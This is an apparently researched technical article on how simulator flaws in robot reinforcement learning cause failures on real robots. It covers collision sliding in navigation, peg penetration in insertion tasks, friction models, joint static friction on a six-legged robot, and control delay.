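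The setting mattered because FGPrompt had supported a surprising scientific claim. It used a small neural network that received the robot's view and the goal photograph stacked together, and it learned entirely from trial and error. Its published success rate of 92% nearly matched the 94% of DEBiT, a much larger network that had first learned to compare pairs of images. Pre-training therefore looked unnecessary. Monaci and colleagues trained both designs themselves under identical conditions, with sliding on and off, and measured success in simulated homes:

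| Training | Testing | FGPrompt's design | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on | Sliding on | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Sliding off | Sliding off | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Sliding on | Sliding off | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Sliding on, then further training with it off | Sliding off | 65.7% | 79.6% |

When walls stopped the robot, the small network fell to 31.7%, while DEBiT kept most of its performance. The two designs had seemed equal only because of a default setting.

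DEBiT also gives clearer evidence than the 2019 averages that robots learned to depend on sliding. Two copies of the same network were tested with the same solid walls, and the copy trained with sliding scored 22 points lower than the copy trained without it. Most of its failures were timeouts. Many of the robots were stuck against obstacles far from the goal, probably because they had learned to slide past such obstacles.

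The smaller network did better when it was first trained with sliding. It then scored 54.6% against solid walls, compared with 31.7% when it was trained only with solid walls. Monaci and colleagues found that the network trained only with solid walls kept getting stuck during training, and they suspect that it therefore seldom came near enough to a goal to learn to recognise one. Further training with sliding off raised the 54.6% score to 65.7%. The Apollo humanoid's engineers also began with forgiving physics. Monaci and colleagues worked only in simulation, so their results establish the dependence on sliding but don't show how either network would drive a real robot.

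In vision-and-language navigation, where a robot follows written directions through a building, sliding is still the usual setting. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six published systems on 1,839 simulated episodes with sliding on and then off. Turning sliding off lowered their success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav's fell the most, from 67.5% to 31.4%. Only three of the papers that Pham and colleagues surveyed with standard results on this kind of task specified which setting they had used.

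Sliding also hides collisions from programs that detect them by checking whether a forward step failed to move the robot. Pham and colleagues found that this check missed 78% to 88% of the episodes in which the simulator registered contact. Using the simulator's records, they found contact in 38.5% to 56.8% of successful episodes.

Much of the lost success came from robots that could not slide and often pressed against the same obstacle again and again. Pham and colleagues added a small program that remembered where a forward step had failed, checked the depth camera for obstacles, and turned the robot toward open space. Without retraining, it recovered 49% to 81% of the success that five of the systems had lost, and it raised OmniNav back to 60.7%. They have not tried it on a physical robot, where collisions do more harm. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied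 Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) identifies collisions as an often critical cause of failure in real-robot tests of such systems. In one case, the robot hit an obstacle too low for its laser scanner to detect.

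## Insertion policies and parts that pass through each other

Habitat keeps a robot out of walls by checking a map, so it computes no contact forces. Simulating a robot arm that fits parts together requires a physics engine that does compute them. In the standard test, peg-in-hole, the arm must push a peg into a hole barely wider than the peg. A real peg that arrives slightly off centre hits the rim and stops, but in a simulator that lets parts overlap, the peg can sink into the rim and keep going. The policy then earns reward for an insertion that no real robot could make.

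### How far simulated parts sink into each other

Most engines handle contact in one of two ways. A soft contact is a stiff spring, like the simulated floor under the falling foot, and it pushes back only once the bodies overlap. Once the forces balance, the depth of the overlap is

$$d = \frac{F}{k}$$

where $F$ is the pressing force and $k$ is the stiffness of the contact. For example, if an arm pushes a peg with 20 newtons against a surface with a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, the peg sinks 1 millimetre. The pegs in the best-known study of this problem had a clearance, or gap between peg and hole, of only 0.5 to 0.6 millimetres. An ordinary push can therefore produce an overlap nearly twice as large as the gap that the policy must find.

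Small overlaps matter most at the edge of the hole, because many engines push overlapping bodies apart along the shortest way out. Suppose a peg is off centre and 0.3 millimetres of its bottom edge lies over the rim. While the peg has sunk less than 0.3 millimetres into the rim, the shortest way out is upward, and the engine holds the peg up as a real rim would. Once the peg sinks further, the shortest way out is sideways, so the engine pushes it towards the middle of the hole and it slides in. With the stiffness above, a downward push of just over 6 newtons is enough to cause this. A policy could learn to press hard instead of aligning the peg.

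A hard contact treats overlap as a violation that the engine must correct within the time step. If $g$ is the gap between two bodies and $f$ is the contact force, the rule is

$$g \ge 0, \qquad f \ge 0, \qquad g\,f = 0$$

The bodies may not overlap, the force between them can only push, and it acts only when they touch. *Midas* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists PhysX, Bullet and ODE among the engines built on this kind of rule.

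Hard contacts still leave some overlap in practice. *DeVI* (2026), which presents a method for teaching simulated humanoids to handle objects, explains that the solver improves its answer in repeated passes but stops after a fixed number, even if some contacts still break the rule. The error grows when several fingers touch an object in the same time step, because the solver must then satisfy many contacts at once.

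The simulated shapes of the parts can also be wrong. MuJoCo computes contact between convex hulls, the shapes that a tightly stretched skin would make around each part. A hull fills in any hole, so engineers build a hole out of several convex pieces. In *Blind Precise Assembly*, Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026) found that the automatic tools for this leave some wall material inside the hole. They dropped a 16-millimetre peg, upright and centred, from one millimetre above the plate. With the default settings of every automatic method they tried, the peg stopped on the rim or jammed. It fell cleanly through a hole they had built from exactly fitting pieces.

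False contacts make a simulator too strict, blocking insertions that would work. In other scenes, they throw objects out of their containers. Chen and colleagues found that Bullet blocked valid insertions in some tests and let parts overlap deeply in others. The engine keeps a default margin of 1 millimetre around each body, so it could fit a 5-millimetre beam into a 10-millimetre notch but not a 9-millimetre beam.

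Midas, their own simulator, uses a third approach called Incremental Potential Contact. It adds an energy that rises without limit as the gap closes:

$$b(g) = -(g - \hat{g})^2 \,\ln\frac{g}{\hat{g}} \qquad \text{for } 0 < g < \hat{g}$$

Here $\hat{g}$ is the distance at which the barrier starts to act. The simulator also checks the path of every proposed movement for collisions, so a part cannot jump past the barrier in a single step. This guarantees that parts never overlap, but the simulator must solve an optimisation problem at every time step, which adds computing time.

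### IndustReal and its penalty on penetration

In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a Franka robot arm to pick up, carry and insert gears, electrical plugs, and round and rectangular pegs 8 to 16 millimetres across. They trained it in Isaac Gym at 120 physics steps per second, the highest rate their computing budget allowed. At that rate, a peg moving at 5 centimetres per second travels 0.4 millimetres between steps, which is most of the clearance between peg and hole.

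Their usual training methods worked for picking and placing but produced insertion policies that succeeded only about 12% of the time. They added three things: a reward based on how well the shapes lined up, a curriculum that gradually made the starting positions harder, and a "simulation-aware policy update" that gives less credit to episodes in which the parts overlap. The update measures the overlap as follows:

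1. It picks 1,000 points on and inside the peg.
2. It works out where those points lie relative to the socket, the part that contains the hole.
3. For each point that lies inside the socket's solid material, it measures the distance to the socket's surface.
4. It takes the largest of these distances as the penetration depth $d$.

The depth then affects learning through two rules. The filter leaves an episode out of the policy update if $d$ exceeds 1 millimetre. The weight multiplies the episode's total reward by

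$$w = 1 - \tanh\left(\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets how quickly the credit falls. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so an episode without overlap keeps its full reward and an episode with deep overlap keeps almost none. Because the weight also shrinks the bonus for success, a policy cannot make up for deep overlap by finishing the task.

Tang and colleagues trained insertion policies for the pegs in four ways, all with the new reward and the curriculum. They tested each version in simulation with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. The table shows each version's measured success rate and the credit it would give to two example episodes if $\varepsilon$ were 1 millimetre.

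| Training version | Credit at 0.4 mm overlap | Credit at 1.5 mm overlap | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 100% | below 40% |
| Filter only | 100% | none | below 40% |
| Weight only | 62% | 9% | below 40% |
| Filter and weight | 62% | none | 84.9–87.6% |

The result for the last version is a range because Tang and colleagues counted successes in several ways. The strictest count included only insertions whose overlap stayed below 0.5 millimetres, and the loosest included every insertion. The best policy's score varied by less than three points between counts, so nearly all its insertions stayed within the 0.5-millimetre limit.

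In the example, success more than doubled from the third version to the fourth, which is surprising because they differ only in whether an episode with deep overlap gets a little credit or none. Such episodes may harm training a lot even at low weight. Chance may also have contributed, since the five seeds seem to have varied the tests rather than the training. If so, each row reports results for a single trained policy, and a second training run might have narrowed the difference.

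### What the IndustReal experiment showed

The comparison is good evidence that penalising penetration helped the policy learn, but much weaker evidence that the unpenalised policy had found an exploit. A policy that had learned to push pegs through the rim would score well when every insertion counted and badly when only clean ones did. The unpenalised policy stayed below 40% by both measures, so it usually failed to insert the peg at all.

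Overlap can hinder learning without producing a successful exploit. A peg that sinks into the rim gets slightly closer to its goal, which raises the reward, so the policy may keep pressing there instead of searching for the hole. This would explain the low scores, but the success rates alone cannot confirm it. Tang and colleagues did show that overlaps occurred during training, and they cite earlier work warning that agents exploit them.

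They then ran their policies on a real Franka arm. They report success rates of 83% to 99% over 600 trials, and their main table covers 400 of these:

| Task on the real robot | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a peg | 158 of 160 | 99% |
| Inserting a part placed in the gripper | 100 of 120 | 83% |
| Picking, carrying and inserting | 107 of 120 | 89% |

In the insertion test, pegs were the hardest parts to insert, with 46 successes out of 60, compared with 37 out of 40 for gears and 17 out of 20 for plugs. Some parts slipped in the gripper, and others wedged, meaning they tilted and jammed against opposite sides of the hole. A simulator with soft contacts may understate how serious wedging is, because it can let a jammed peg sink slightly into the walls and come free.

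The robot trials included no insertion policy trained without the penalty. Tang and colleagues did compare methods on hardware, but to test a controller that adds each new command to the previous target position instead of the arm's current position, so that small errors caused by joint friction do not persist. That comparison used a simple reaching task and gives no evidence about penetration. The claim that an unpenalised insertion policy would fail on a real robot is therefore an inference. A simple test would be to run all four versions on the same arm and count the insertions.

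Marougkas, Metha Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Model-based Control and RL for Sim2Real Transfer of Tight Insertion Policies*, followed the same reasoning and gave the policy a negative reward for overlap, explicitly to stop it from exploiting Isaac Gym. Their method uses reinforcement learning to correct a hand-designed rule that pulls the peg towards the hole and pushes it away from the walls. On small pegs in simulation, with exact position readings, it succeeded every time, compared with 92% for Tang and colleagues' method. On pegs 50 millimetres wide, with tolerances from about 2 down to 0.1 millimetres, it succeeded 99% of the time and Tang and colleagues' method 27%. The two methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to measure the effect of the penalty, but it does show that a penetration penalty alone does not make a method work on new parts.

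### Pegs that ended up inside the wall

The clearest documented case of a policy exploiting penetration comes from Chen and colleagues at Alphabet's Everyday Robots and the University of California, Los Angeles. They trained the same policy network on one task in two simulators, Bullet and Midas. A gripper had to lower a cylinder with a radius of 35 millimetres into a container with an inner radius of 40 millimetres, starting from a random position above it. The policy took only the cylinder's position as input and output its velocity. It was rewarded for moving the cylinder down inside the container and received a large bonus for reaching the target depth, with a larger bonus for getting there sooner.

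After about 20 rounds of training, the policy trained in Midas succeeded more than 90% of the time and the one trained in Bullet about 75%. After 30 rounds, the researchers ran 200 tests with each policy and recorded where the inserted cylinders ended up. A cylinder that fits inside the container must have its centre within 5 millimetres of the container's axis. Every successful insertion in Midas met this condition, but about 95% of those in Bullet did not. In those cases, the cylinder had reached the right depth with part of it inside the container's wall.

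If the Bullet success rate stayed near 75%, physically possible insertions made up only about 4% of all attempts. Yet the 5-millimetre gap was generous enough that a policy could easily have aimed for the middle. The reward did little to encourage this, since sideways position mattered only if the wall stopped the cylinder. The gripper's motors may have made the problem worse. A motor with a commanded velocity applies whatever force it needs to maintain that velocity, up to its limit, so the solver had to balance the command against the rule that parts may not overlap.

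This case fully answers the first question, because the successes were physically impossible. It partly answers the third, since the impossible insertions disappeared when the researchers trained in a simulator without overlap. A stricter test would run the unchanged Bullet policy in Midas. The results come from two simulators, so they do not show what the Bullet policy would do to a real container, although it would presumably drive the cylinder into the rim. Chen and colleagues then made the task harder by widening the cylinder to leave only 1 millimetre of space on each side. The policy trained in Midas still succeeded in 85 of 100 tests.

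### Grasps that overlap the object

Grasping can hide the same error, because an object that overlaps the fingers may still rise with the hand. Chen and colleagues showed this with a gripper that followed fixed commands, not a learned policy. In Bullet, one jaw passed through the 2-millimetre wall of a cup. The cup rose with the gripper but stayed stuck when the jaws opened. In Midas, the jaws stayed outside the cup even with ten times the force.

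A test that only checks whether the object has left the table would count the lift as a success. *IPC-GraspSim* (2021), a grasping simulator that also uses the barrier approach, uses this test but prevents the overlap in the physics. It warns that many other simulators, including Isaac Gym, need manual tuning to avoid overlap. *DexGraspNet* (2022), a large collection of simulated grasps for robotic hands, tests each grasp in Isaac Gym by applying gravity in six directions in turn. It rejects any grasp with an overlap deeper than 1 millimetre, even if the hand keeps hold of the object.

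Overlap can also come from the motion that a policy learns to copy. Engineers often record a human hand and convert the movement to a robot hand by matching the joint angles. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, points out that this measure does not include the object. Suppose a finger has segments of 45, 25 and 20 millimetres and an error of 3 degrees at each joint. If the finger is nearly straight and the errors all go the same way, the fingertip moves by about 8 millimetres. That is more than the thickness of a pencil, so the finger can overlap a pencil it should only touch, even though each joint angle is nearly right. The survey also criticises one method for measuring penetration only in the reference motion, before the policy runs, because a reference without penetration does not guarantee that the policy will avoid it.

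General claims about such exploits are easier to find than tested examples. *Fifty Failures a Day*, an investor's essay on robotics, states that learning agents will "lean into the penetration" of MuJoCo's soft contacts, but it names no robot that did. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of force-based grasping with robotic hands, reports that policies frequently exploit unrealistic physics, typically friction, and then fail on the real robot. To avoid this, the researchers turned the simulated hand palm upwards and dropped objects into it, so the policy could learn to close its fingers without first having to push objects around on a table. This was a sensible precaution, but it does not show whether earlier policies had failed because of friction.

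### Insertion training in 2026

Some insertion policies transfer well without any explicit penalty on penetration. In *Variable Compliance Control for Robotic Peg-in-Hole Assembly*, Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) trained a policy in the simulator Gazebo to insert a block-shaped peg with 1 millimetre of clearance. Without further training, the policy succeeded on a real arm in 19 of 20 trials when it knew the hole's exact position, but in only 30% of trials with a 5-degree error in the hole's orientation. The researchers blamed friction, which is difficult to simulate.

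Their reward did limit overlap indirectly. It favoured low contact force, and an episode ended with a penalty if the force exceeded a limit $F_{\max}$. By the spring relation, a contact with stiffness $k$ can sink no further than $F_{\max}/k$ under that force, so the force limit also limited depth. They also varied surface stiffness between episodes, so the policy could not rely on any particular depth.

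Bronars and colleagues, at MIT, improved the simulator's geometry instead. Their tool builds each hole from convex pieces that never intrude into the opening. They trained 12,288 simulated robots at once on thousands of parts, with the physics running at 1,000 steps per second, about eight times the rate Tang and colleagues used. The policy had no camera or force sensor and was not told where the hole was, so it had to find the hole by touch, using the arm's joint readings. On a real arm, it inserted eight kinds of peg, with clearances of 0.5 to 1.5 millimetres, in 173 of 237 trials, or 73%. The real-arm trials did not include a policy trained on less accurate holes, so they do not show how much the geometry contributed to this result.

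Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent result in *InsertAnything*. They trained a policy in Isaac Lab on a single task, inserting a hexagonal peg with 0.1 millimetres of clearance. Without further training, it completed 152 of 160 real insertions (95.0%) across eight new tasks, including USB and power plugs, a gear and three connectors from electric vehicle batteries. Separate policies for five hole shapes completed all 20 tasks in ManipulationNet's peg-in-hole benchmark, which uses standard parts with clearances down to 0.02 millimetres.

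In real tests on four shapes with a clearance of 0.02 millimetres, policies with readings from fingertip force sensors succeeded in 75 of 80 trials, compared with 45 of 80 for policies that knew only positions and velocities. When the researchers gave the policies a wrong position for a hexagonal hole, force readings raised success from 31 to 38 trials out of 45 and lowered the average peak force from 3.08 to 2.65 newtons.

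The reward in this system contains no term for penetration, but the simulated parts may still have overlapped. With the stiffness in the earlier example, a push of 2.65 newtons would sink a peg by 0.13 millimetres, more than six times the tightest clearance. The real insertions show that the policies did not depend on any overlap. Ma and colleagues varied friction, the controller's stiffness and the strength of the force signal during training, and their policies learned to respond to contact by moving sideways, which also works on a real rim.

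The policy still learned to raise its reward without inserting the peg under an earlier version of the reward, which measured the distance between matching points on the peg and its target position. When the policy could not get the peg into the hole, it set the peg down beside the block containing the hole, which brought the peg to nearly the right height. A real arm can do the same, so this was a badly specified reward and not a simulator exploit, and a better contact solver would not have fixed it. Ma and colleagues changed the reward so that downward progress counted for more when the peg was lined up with the hole. With force readings, success in simulation rose from almost zero to 98%.

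## A six-legged robot trained without joint friction

Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues blamed friction when their insertion policy struggled on a real arm. Simulators simplify the friction between surfaces, and many leave out the friction inside a robot's joints. As a result, a robot with stiff joints can learn to walk well in simulation but fall over in reality, as a six-legged robot from Lenovo did.

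### Friction between surfaces

Most engines start from Coulomb's law, which limits the sideways force at a contact to a fixed multiple of the force pressing the surfaces together:

$$\sqrt{f_x^2 + f_y^2} \le \mu N$$

Here $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the sideways forces, $N$ is the pressing force and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. The surfaces stick while the total sideways force is below the limit and slide when it reaches the limit. The law describes how contacts behave without modelling the microscopic cause, so *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) calls such models "phenomenological".

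The friction coefficient is also the slope at which a flat object begins to slip, according to the *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's manual. A coefficient of 1 corresponds to 45 degrees, and 0.5 to about 27 degrees. The same angles limit how far a leg's push can lean from the vertical before the foot slips. If the simulated floor has a coefficient of 1 and the real floor 0.5, a policy can learn to push at 40 degrees in simulation, and the robot's feet will then slip on the real floor.

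On a graph of the three forces, the permitted combinations fill a cone. A round cone is awkward to compute with, so many engines replace it with a four-sided pyramid. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, describe a pyramid that limits $f_x$ and $f_y$ separately, so its corners stick out beyond the cone. MuJoCo's pyramid has its edges on the cone, so its flat sides cut inside. For a foot that presses on the floor with 50 newtons, with a coefficient of 0.6, the largest sideways forces are:

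| Friction rule | Along an axis | Along a diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Coulomb's cone | 30 N | 30 N |
| Pyramid with separate limits | 30 N | 42 N |
| MuJoCo's pyramid | 30 N | 21 N |

Separate friction limits along each axis make the simulated grip 41% too strong along the diagonals, and a policy could learn to exploit this by pushing in those directions. MuJoCo's pyramid makes the grip up to 29% too weak there, so the task becomes harder than it really is. Friction on a sliding body should point straight backward, but separate limits turn it toward a corner of the pyramid they form. When Le Lidec and colleagues slid a simulated cube across a plane, it drifted off its straight path.

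*Reinforcement Learning-Based Model Matching in COBRA, a Slithering Snake Robot* (2024) reports that the engine ODE also offers a cruder friction rule, which sets one maximum sideways force regardless of load. If an engineer sets that maximum to 30 newtons, a foot pressing on the floor with only 5 newtons can still push sideways with 30, while Coulomb's law with a coefficient of 0.6 would allow 3. A policy could gain speed by pushing with feet that barely touch the ground.

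Soft contacts cause a different error, a slow creep. Under Coulomb's law of friction, a contact doesn't slide until the force along it exceeds a limit. The abrupt change between sticking and sliding is hard to compute, so some engines make friction proportional to sliding speed, $f = cv$, until it reaches the limit. The contact can then resist a push only while it slides. With $c$ at 1,000 newton-seconds per metre, for example, an object weighing 2 newtons would slip through a gripper's fingers at 2 millimetres per second, or 2 centimetres in ten seconds. Creep makes objects harder to hold but easier to nudge, because even the lightest push moves them. A policy could learn to position parts with pushes too weak to move them on a real table.

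Experts disagree about how much this matters. Le Lidec and colleagues, mostly at the French research institute Inria, describe the softness in MuJoCo's contacts as a numerical trick with no physical purpose. When they softened the contacts under a simulated four-legged robot and pushed it sideways, its feet oscillated. They also note that a sliding body in such an engine hovers above the surface at a height equal to the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. With a 2-millisecond step, a coefficient of 0.6 and a speed of 1 metre per second, the gap is 1.2 millimetres. MuJoCo's developers accept that their model has such effects but argue that perfectly hard contact is also an approximation, because real materials deform, especially the soft parts that robots touch things with.

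The choice of contact model matters most when feet slide. Le Lidec and colleagues used several contact models to simulate a four-legged robot with a controller that plans its steps. The robot moved at almost the same speed in all of them on flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, but the speeds soon diverged on bumpy ground with a coefficient of 0.3. These runs were in simulation, so they show how much the models' results differ but not which model would best predict a real robot's gait.

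### Friction inside the joints

Seals, bearings and gears cause static friction inside each joint. It acts before the joint moves, so an engine can't compute it as a force that grows with speed. MuJoCo instead applies whatever force keeps the joint still, up to a maximum the user sets.

Many users never set a value for joint friction. The usual file format for describing robots treats it as optional and defaults to zero, according to a post on ROS Answers, a forum for robot programmers. NVIDIA's PhysX engine accepts separate values for static, dynamic and viscous friction on each joint axis, but someone still has to measure them.

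Leaving out this friction makes a simulated robot more responsive than a real one. Suppose a controller applies 20 newton-metres of torque per radian of position error. A joint with 0.05 newton-metres of friction starts to move once the error exceeds about 0.14 degrees. A joint with 0.44 does not move until the error exceeds about 1.3 degrees, which displaces the foot of a 30-centimetre lower leg by about 7 millimetres. A policy trained without friction can come to rely on small corrections that a joint with high friction does not make.

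### The Saturn Lite's joints

In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hu, Sun and colleagues encountered this problem with the Saturn Lite, a six-legged robot from Lenovo's research laboratory in Shanghai. It weighs 32 kilograms and has three motors in each leg. Its joints have roughly the same torque as those of the Go1, a popular four-legged robot that weighs only 12 kilograms. The extra weight helps the Saturn Lite run for two hours, compared with about 20 minutes for the Go1.

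Hu and colleagues describe each joint with the equations

$$I\ddot{\theta} + B\dot{\theta} = \tau - b\,\mathrm{sign}(\dot{\theta}), \qquad \tau = k_m\left[k_p(a - \theta) - k_d\dot{\theta}\right]$$

where $\theta$ is the joint's angle, $a$ is the angle that the policy commands, and $\tau$ is the motor's torque. $I$ is the joint's inertia, $B$ is its viscous friction, which grows with speed, and $b$ is its static friction. The constants $k_p$ and $k_d$ set how strongly the controller corrects position and speed, and $k_m$ is the strength of the motor. Combining the two equations gives

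$$I\ddot{\theta} = k_m k_p (a - \theta) - (k_m k_d + B)\,\dot{\theta} - b\,\mathrm{sign}(\dot{\theta})$$

Viscous friction and the controller's $k_d$ appear in a single coefficient, so varying one in training also accounts for variation in the other. No other term can reproduce the effect of the static friction term $b$, because static friction stays the same size however slowly the joint moves, while viscous friction shrinks toward zero as the joint slows. Conventional domain randomization varies everything in this equation except $b$. The model simplifies friction by treating it as the same for moving and resting joints, although a real joint usually takes more force to start moving than to keep moving.

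To measure the friction, the researchers drove the motors of the lower legs back and forth with no load and found the values that best reproduced the motion:

| Lower-leg motor | Go1 | Saturn Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum torque (N·m) | 35.55 | 45 |
| Viscous friction (N·m·s/rad) | 0.034 | 0.070 |
| Static friction (N·m) | 0.048 | 0.442 |
| Static friction as a share of maximum torque | 0.13% | 0.98% |

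Much of the difference comes from the sealing rings. Removing them cut a motor's static friction by 70%, but Hu and colleagues kept them so that the robot would stay waterproof.

Friction equal to one percent of maximum torque could still topple a robot. The corrections that keep a robot balanced probably need much less than maximum torque, so friction can absorb a larger share of them. Gear friction also tends to rise with load, so the joints may have been stiffer under the robot's full weight than in the test.

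### Three ways of training the robot

All three versions of the training used the same learning algorithm. A teacher policy first learned to walk with information that a real robot lacks, such as a map of the terrain and the exact friction values. A student policy then learned to copy the teacher using only the robot's own sensor readings. The versions differed in how they simulated the joints:

- Randomization without static friction varied joint inertia, damping and motor strength by up to 20% either way, and ground friction from 0.2 to 2.0. It also shoved the robot every eight seconds.
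- The learned motor model was a neural network that predicted each joint's torque from its recent positions and speeds. It learned from recordings of the real robot and then replaced the simulated motors in a new round of training.
- Randomization with static friction used the same kind of variation and also gave each joint between 0 and 1.2 times a baseline friction value.

The motor model was trained on recordings of the policy that had been trained without static friction. That policy could walk only backward on the real robot, so the recordings included no forward walking or stairs.

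Adding friction to the simulator also caused problems. When Hu and colleagues used the measured value from the start, the simulated robot stood still and learned nothing. They suspect that friction absorbed the random commands of early training. Morgenstein and colleagues say the random movements matter because in light robots they produce a rapid stutter that soon turns into steps. When Hu and colleagues gradually added friction to a policy that could already walk, the real robot shook so badly that it could barely stand. Varying friction over the wide range starting at zero worked, probably because the robot could learn to walk in the episodes with little friction. Hu and colleagues named this the "deception method" because they no longer tried to match the simulated friction to the real robot's.

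### A reversed ranking

The researchers tested each policy in Webots, another simulator, and on the real robot:

| Training | Webots | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Randomization without static friction | Best of the three | Walked backward on flat ground, fell when walking forward |
| Learned motor model | Moved abnormally and eventually failed | Walked forward unsteadily on flat ground, could not climb stairs |
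| Randomization with static friction | Jittered and jumped, but went up and down stairs | Walked steadily and climbed stairs |

An engineer who relied on Webots would have chosen the only policy that could not walk forward on the robot. Of the three pairs of policies, Webots ranked only one in the correct order, placing the policy trained with static friction above the one trained with the motor model.

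The likely explanation is that the joints in Webots, like those in the original training simulator, had no static friction. The policy trained without friction was therefore suited to the joints in Webots but not to those on the robot. A policy trained with friction learns to apply extra torque to get a joint moving. If the joint has no friction, the extra torque makes the leg overshoot, the correction overshoots in the other direction, and the robot jitters. The policy trained with the motor model had the same problem, because that model was trained on data from real, stiff joints.

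Hu and colleagues also conclude that the simulated and real joints behaved differently, but they do not report the friction setting they used in Webots. The idea that both simulators left out joint friction is therefore an inference from how the policies behaved. If it is right, the second simulator gave false reassurance because it had the same error as the first.

Hu and colleagues also report their results only as descriptions. They do not say how many times they tested each policy, how often it fell or how far it walked. They do not say whether they repeated the training, so some of the difference between policies could be due to chance.

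### Exploit or omission

In simulation, the policy walked with a tripod gait, in which three legs support the robot while the other three swing forward. Hu and colleagues explicitly rewarded this gait because a reward designed for four-legged robots had made the robot hop on all six legs at once. They do not report that the policy did anything physically impossible in simulation, and the real robot used the same gait after training with friction.

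The robot clearly failed on hardware, and reasonable evidence links the failure to the missing friction. The policy was probably unprepared for friction rather than exploiting its absence. If the gait had earned its reward from frictionless joints, it should have disappeared when the robot was trained with friction, but the robot walked again and also climbed stairs. Leaving out friction did make the task easier, since the robot learned nothing when trained with the full measured friction from the start, but that alone does not make the resulting behaviour an exploit.

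Friction does not fully explain the failure, however. It resists a joint equally in both directions, so it is unclear why the robot could walk backward but not forward. The robot's weight distribution may have played a part. Two simple tests would help: running the failed policy in simulation with friction added, and running it on a robot without the sealing rings, which would remove most of the friction.

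### Marbles in a maze

Surface friction can cause similar trouble. *Sim-to-Real Transfer Learning using Robustified Controllers in Robotic Tasks involving Complex Dynamics* (van Baar, Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) describes a circular maze mounted on a robot arm at Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratory. The policy used camera images to tilt the maze one degree at a time and roll a marble through four gates to the centre. It earned a point for each gate the marble passed toward the centre and lost a point for each gate it passed moving away.

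The researchers first adjusted MuJoCo's friction and damping by hand until the simulated marble oscillated like the real one. They then trained one policy with those settings fixed and another with friction, damping, marble mass and camera delay varied in every episode. Both learned to solve the simulated maze every time. Each policy then continued training on the robot:

| | Fixed settings | Varied settings |
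|---|---|---|
| Training steps in simulation | 4.5 million | 4.0 million |
| Further training steps on the robot | at least 220,000 | 55,000 |
| Success on the robot afterwards | about 90% | 100% |

At 4.3 steps per second, the further training took about 14 hours for the fixed-settings policy and three and a half hours for the policy trained with varied settings. Training from scratch on the robot took about 3.5 million steps, or more than nine days. In a harder version with two marbles, the policy trained with varied settings succeeded about 75% of the time after 225,000 further steps, while a policy trained only on the robot had a 0% success rate after a million steps.

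This is good evidence that varied training reduces training time on the robot, but weaker evidence about friction, because delay, marble mass and image noise also changed. The researchers give no scores for the two policies before their further training, so it is unclear how badly either first performed on the real maze. *Simulation to Real Transfer Learning with Robustified Policies for Robot Tasks* (van Baar, Corcodel and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of the work, adds only that the marble moved smoothly in simulation and more chaotically in the real maze.

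A later study from the same laboratory tested friction more directly. In *Data-Efficient Learning for Complex and Real-Time Physical Problem Solving using Augmented Simulation*, Ota, Jha and colleagues (2020) used MuJoCo to predict where the marble would roll and planned the tilts from those predictions, without training a policy in advance. The controller failed completely with MuJoCo's default friction. The real maze was much more slippery than the simulated one, so the marble would have rolled further than predicted.

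The researchers then recorded the real marble and searched for the four friction values that best reproduced its motion. With those values, the controller solved the maze in 33 seconds on average. After learning from five runs to correct the remaining errors, it took 27 seconds, though the improvement could be due to chance. Thirteen people using a joystick averaged 110 seconds on their first attempt and 79 on their fifth. Static friction still caused trouble in the innermost ring, where the marble spent 18 seconds, compared with about 4 in each of the others.

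Ota and colleagues' simulator had too much surface friction, whereas the Saturn Lite's simulator probably had too little joint friction. Their controller failed with the original friction values and succeeded with the corrected ones, so they show the link between the error and the failure more clearly than Hu and colleagues do. The controller planned with the wrong values, and nothing suggests that it had exploited the excess friction.

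### Gaits and unrealistic grip

The jittering ant moved forward because its simulated feet slid in a way that real feet did not. Documented examples of gaits that relied on too much grip are harder to find. The closest is in *Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators* (Iscen, Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2019), in which Google researchers trained a four-legged robot called Minitaur in the simulator PyBullet. To guard against simulator exploits, they gave each policy a basic leg rhythm to adjust instead of letting it invent a gait from scratch. They also pushed the simulated robot in random directions.

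The policies trained to walk at up to 0.4 metres per second all worked on the real robot. Those trained for up to 0.8 metres per second mostly completed their runs, but the robot's legs sometimes slipped at the higher speeds. The slipping changed the distance or direction the robot travelled under some policies, though the robot recovered from falls in most trials.

A faster gait usually pushes harder against the ground, so a policy that had learned to rely on too much grip would slip in this way. A policy trained with accurate friction would also slip this way on a dusty patch of floor. Iscen and colleagues did not test which explanation was right. Lowering the simulated friction until the feet slipped as often as on the real floor, and then retraining the policy, would have helped settle the question.

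## Walking policies trained with instant motors and no delay

Static friction keeps a real joint from moving as far as its simulated copy, and latency makes it move later. Policies trained with instant motors and no delay have shaken, sunk to the floor or fallen over on real robots. It is less clear whether any of them exploited the missing delay.

### Why late corrections destabilize a robot

A controller holds a joint in place by measuring its error and pushing back. A prompt push opposes the joint's swing. A late push responds to where the joint used to be, so part of it arrives when the joint is already on its way back, and speeds it up. For a joint at angle $\theta$ with a commanded angle $a$, the motor's torque is

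$$T(t) = k_p\,[a - \theta(t-\tau)] - k_d\,\dot\theta(t-\tau)$$

where $k_p$ is the stiffness of the controller, $k_d$ is its damping and $\tau$ is now the delay. Over a short delay the joint turns by about $\tau\dot\theta$, so the old angle is roughly $\theta - \tau\dot\theta$. Putting this into the stiffness term adds a torque of $k_p\tau\dot\theta$, which points the way the joint is already moving. Delay therefore cancels some of the damping, and it cancels more when the controller is stiff.

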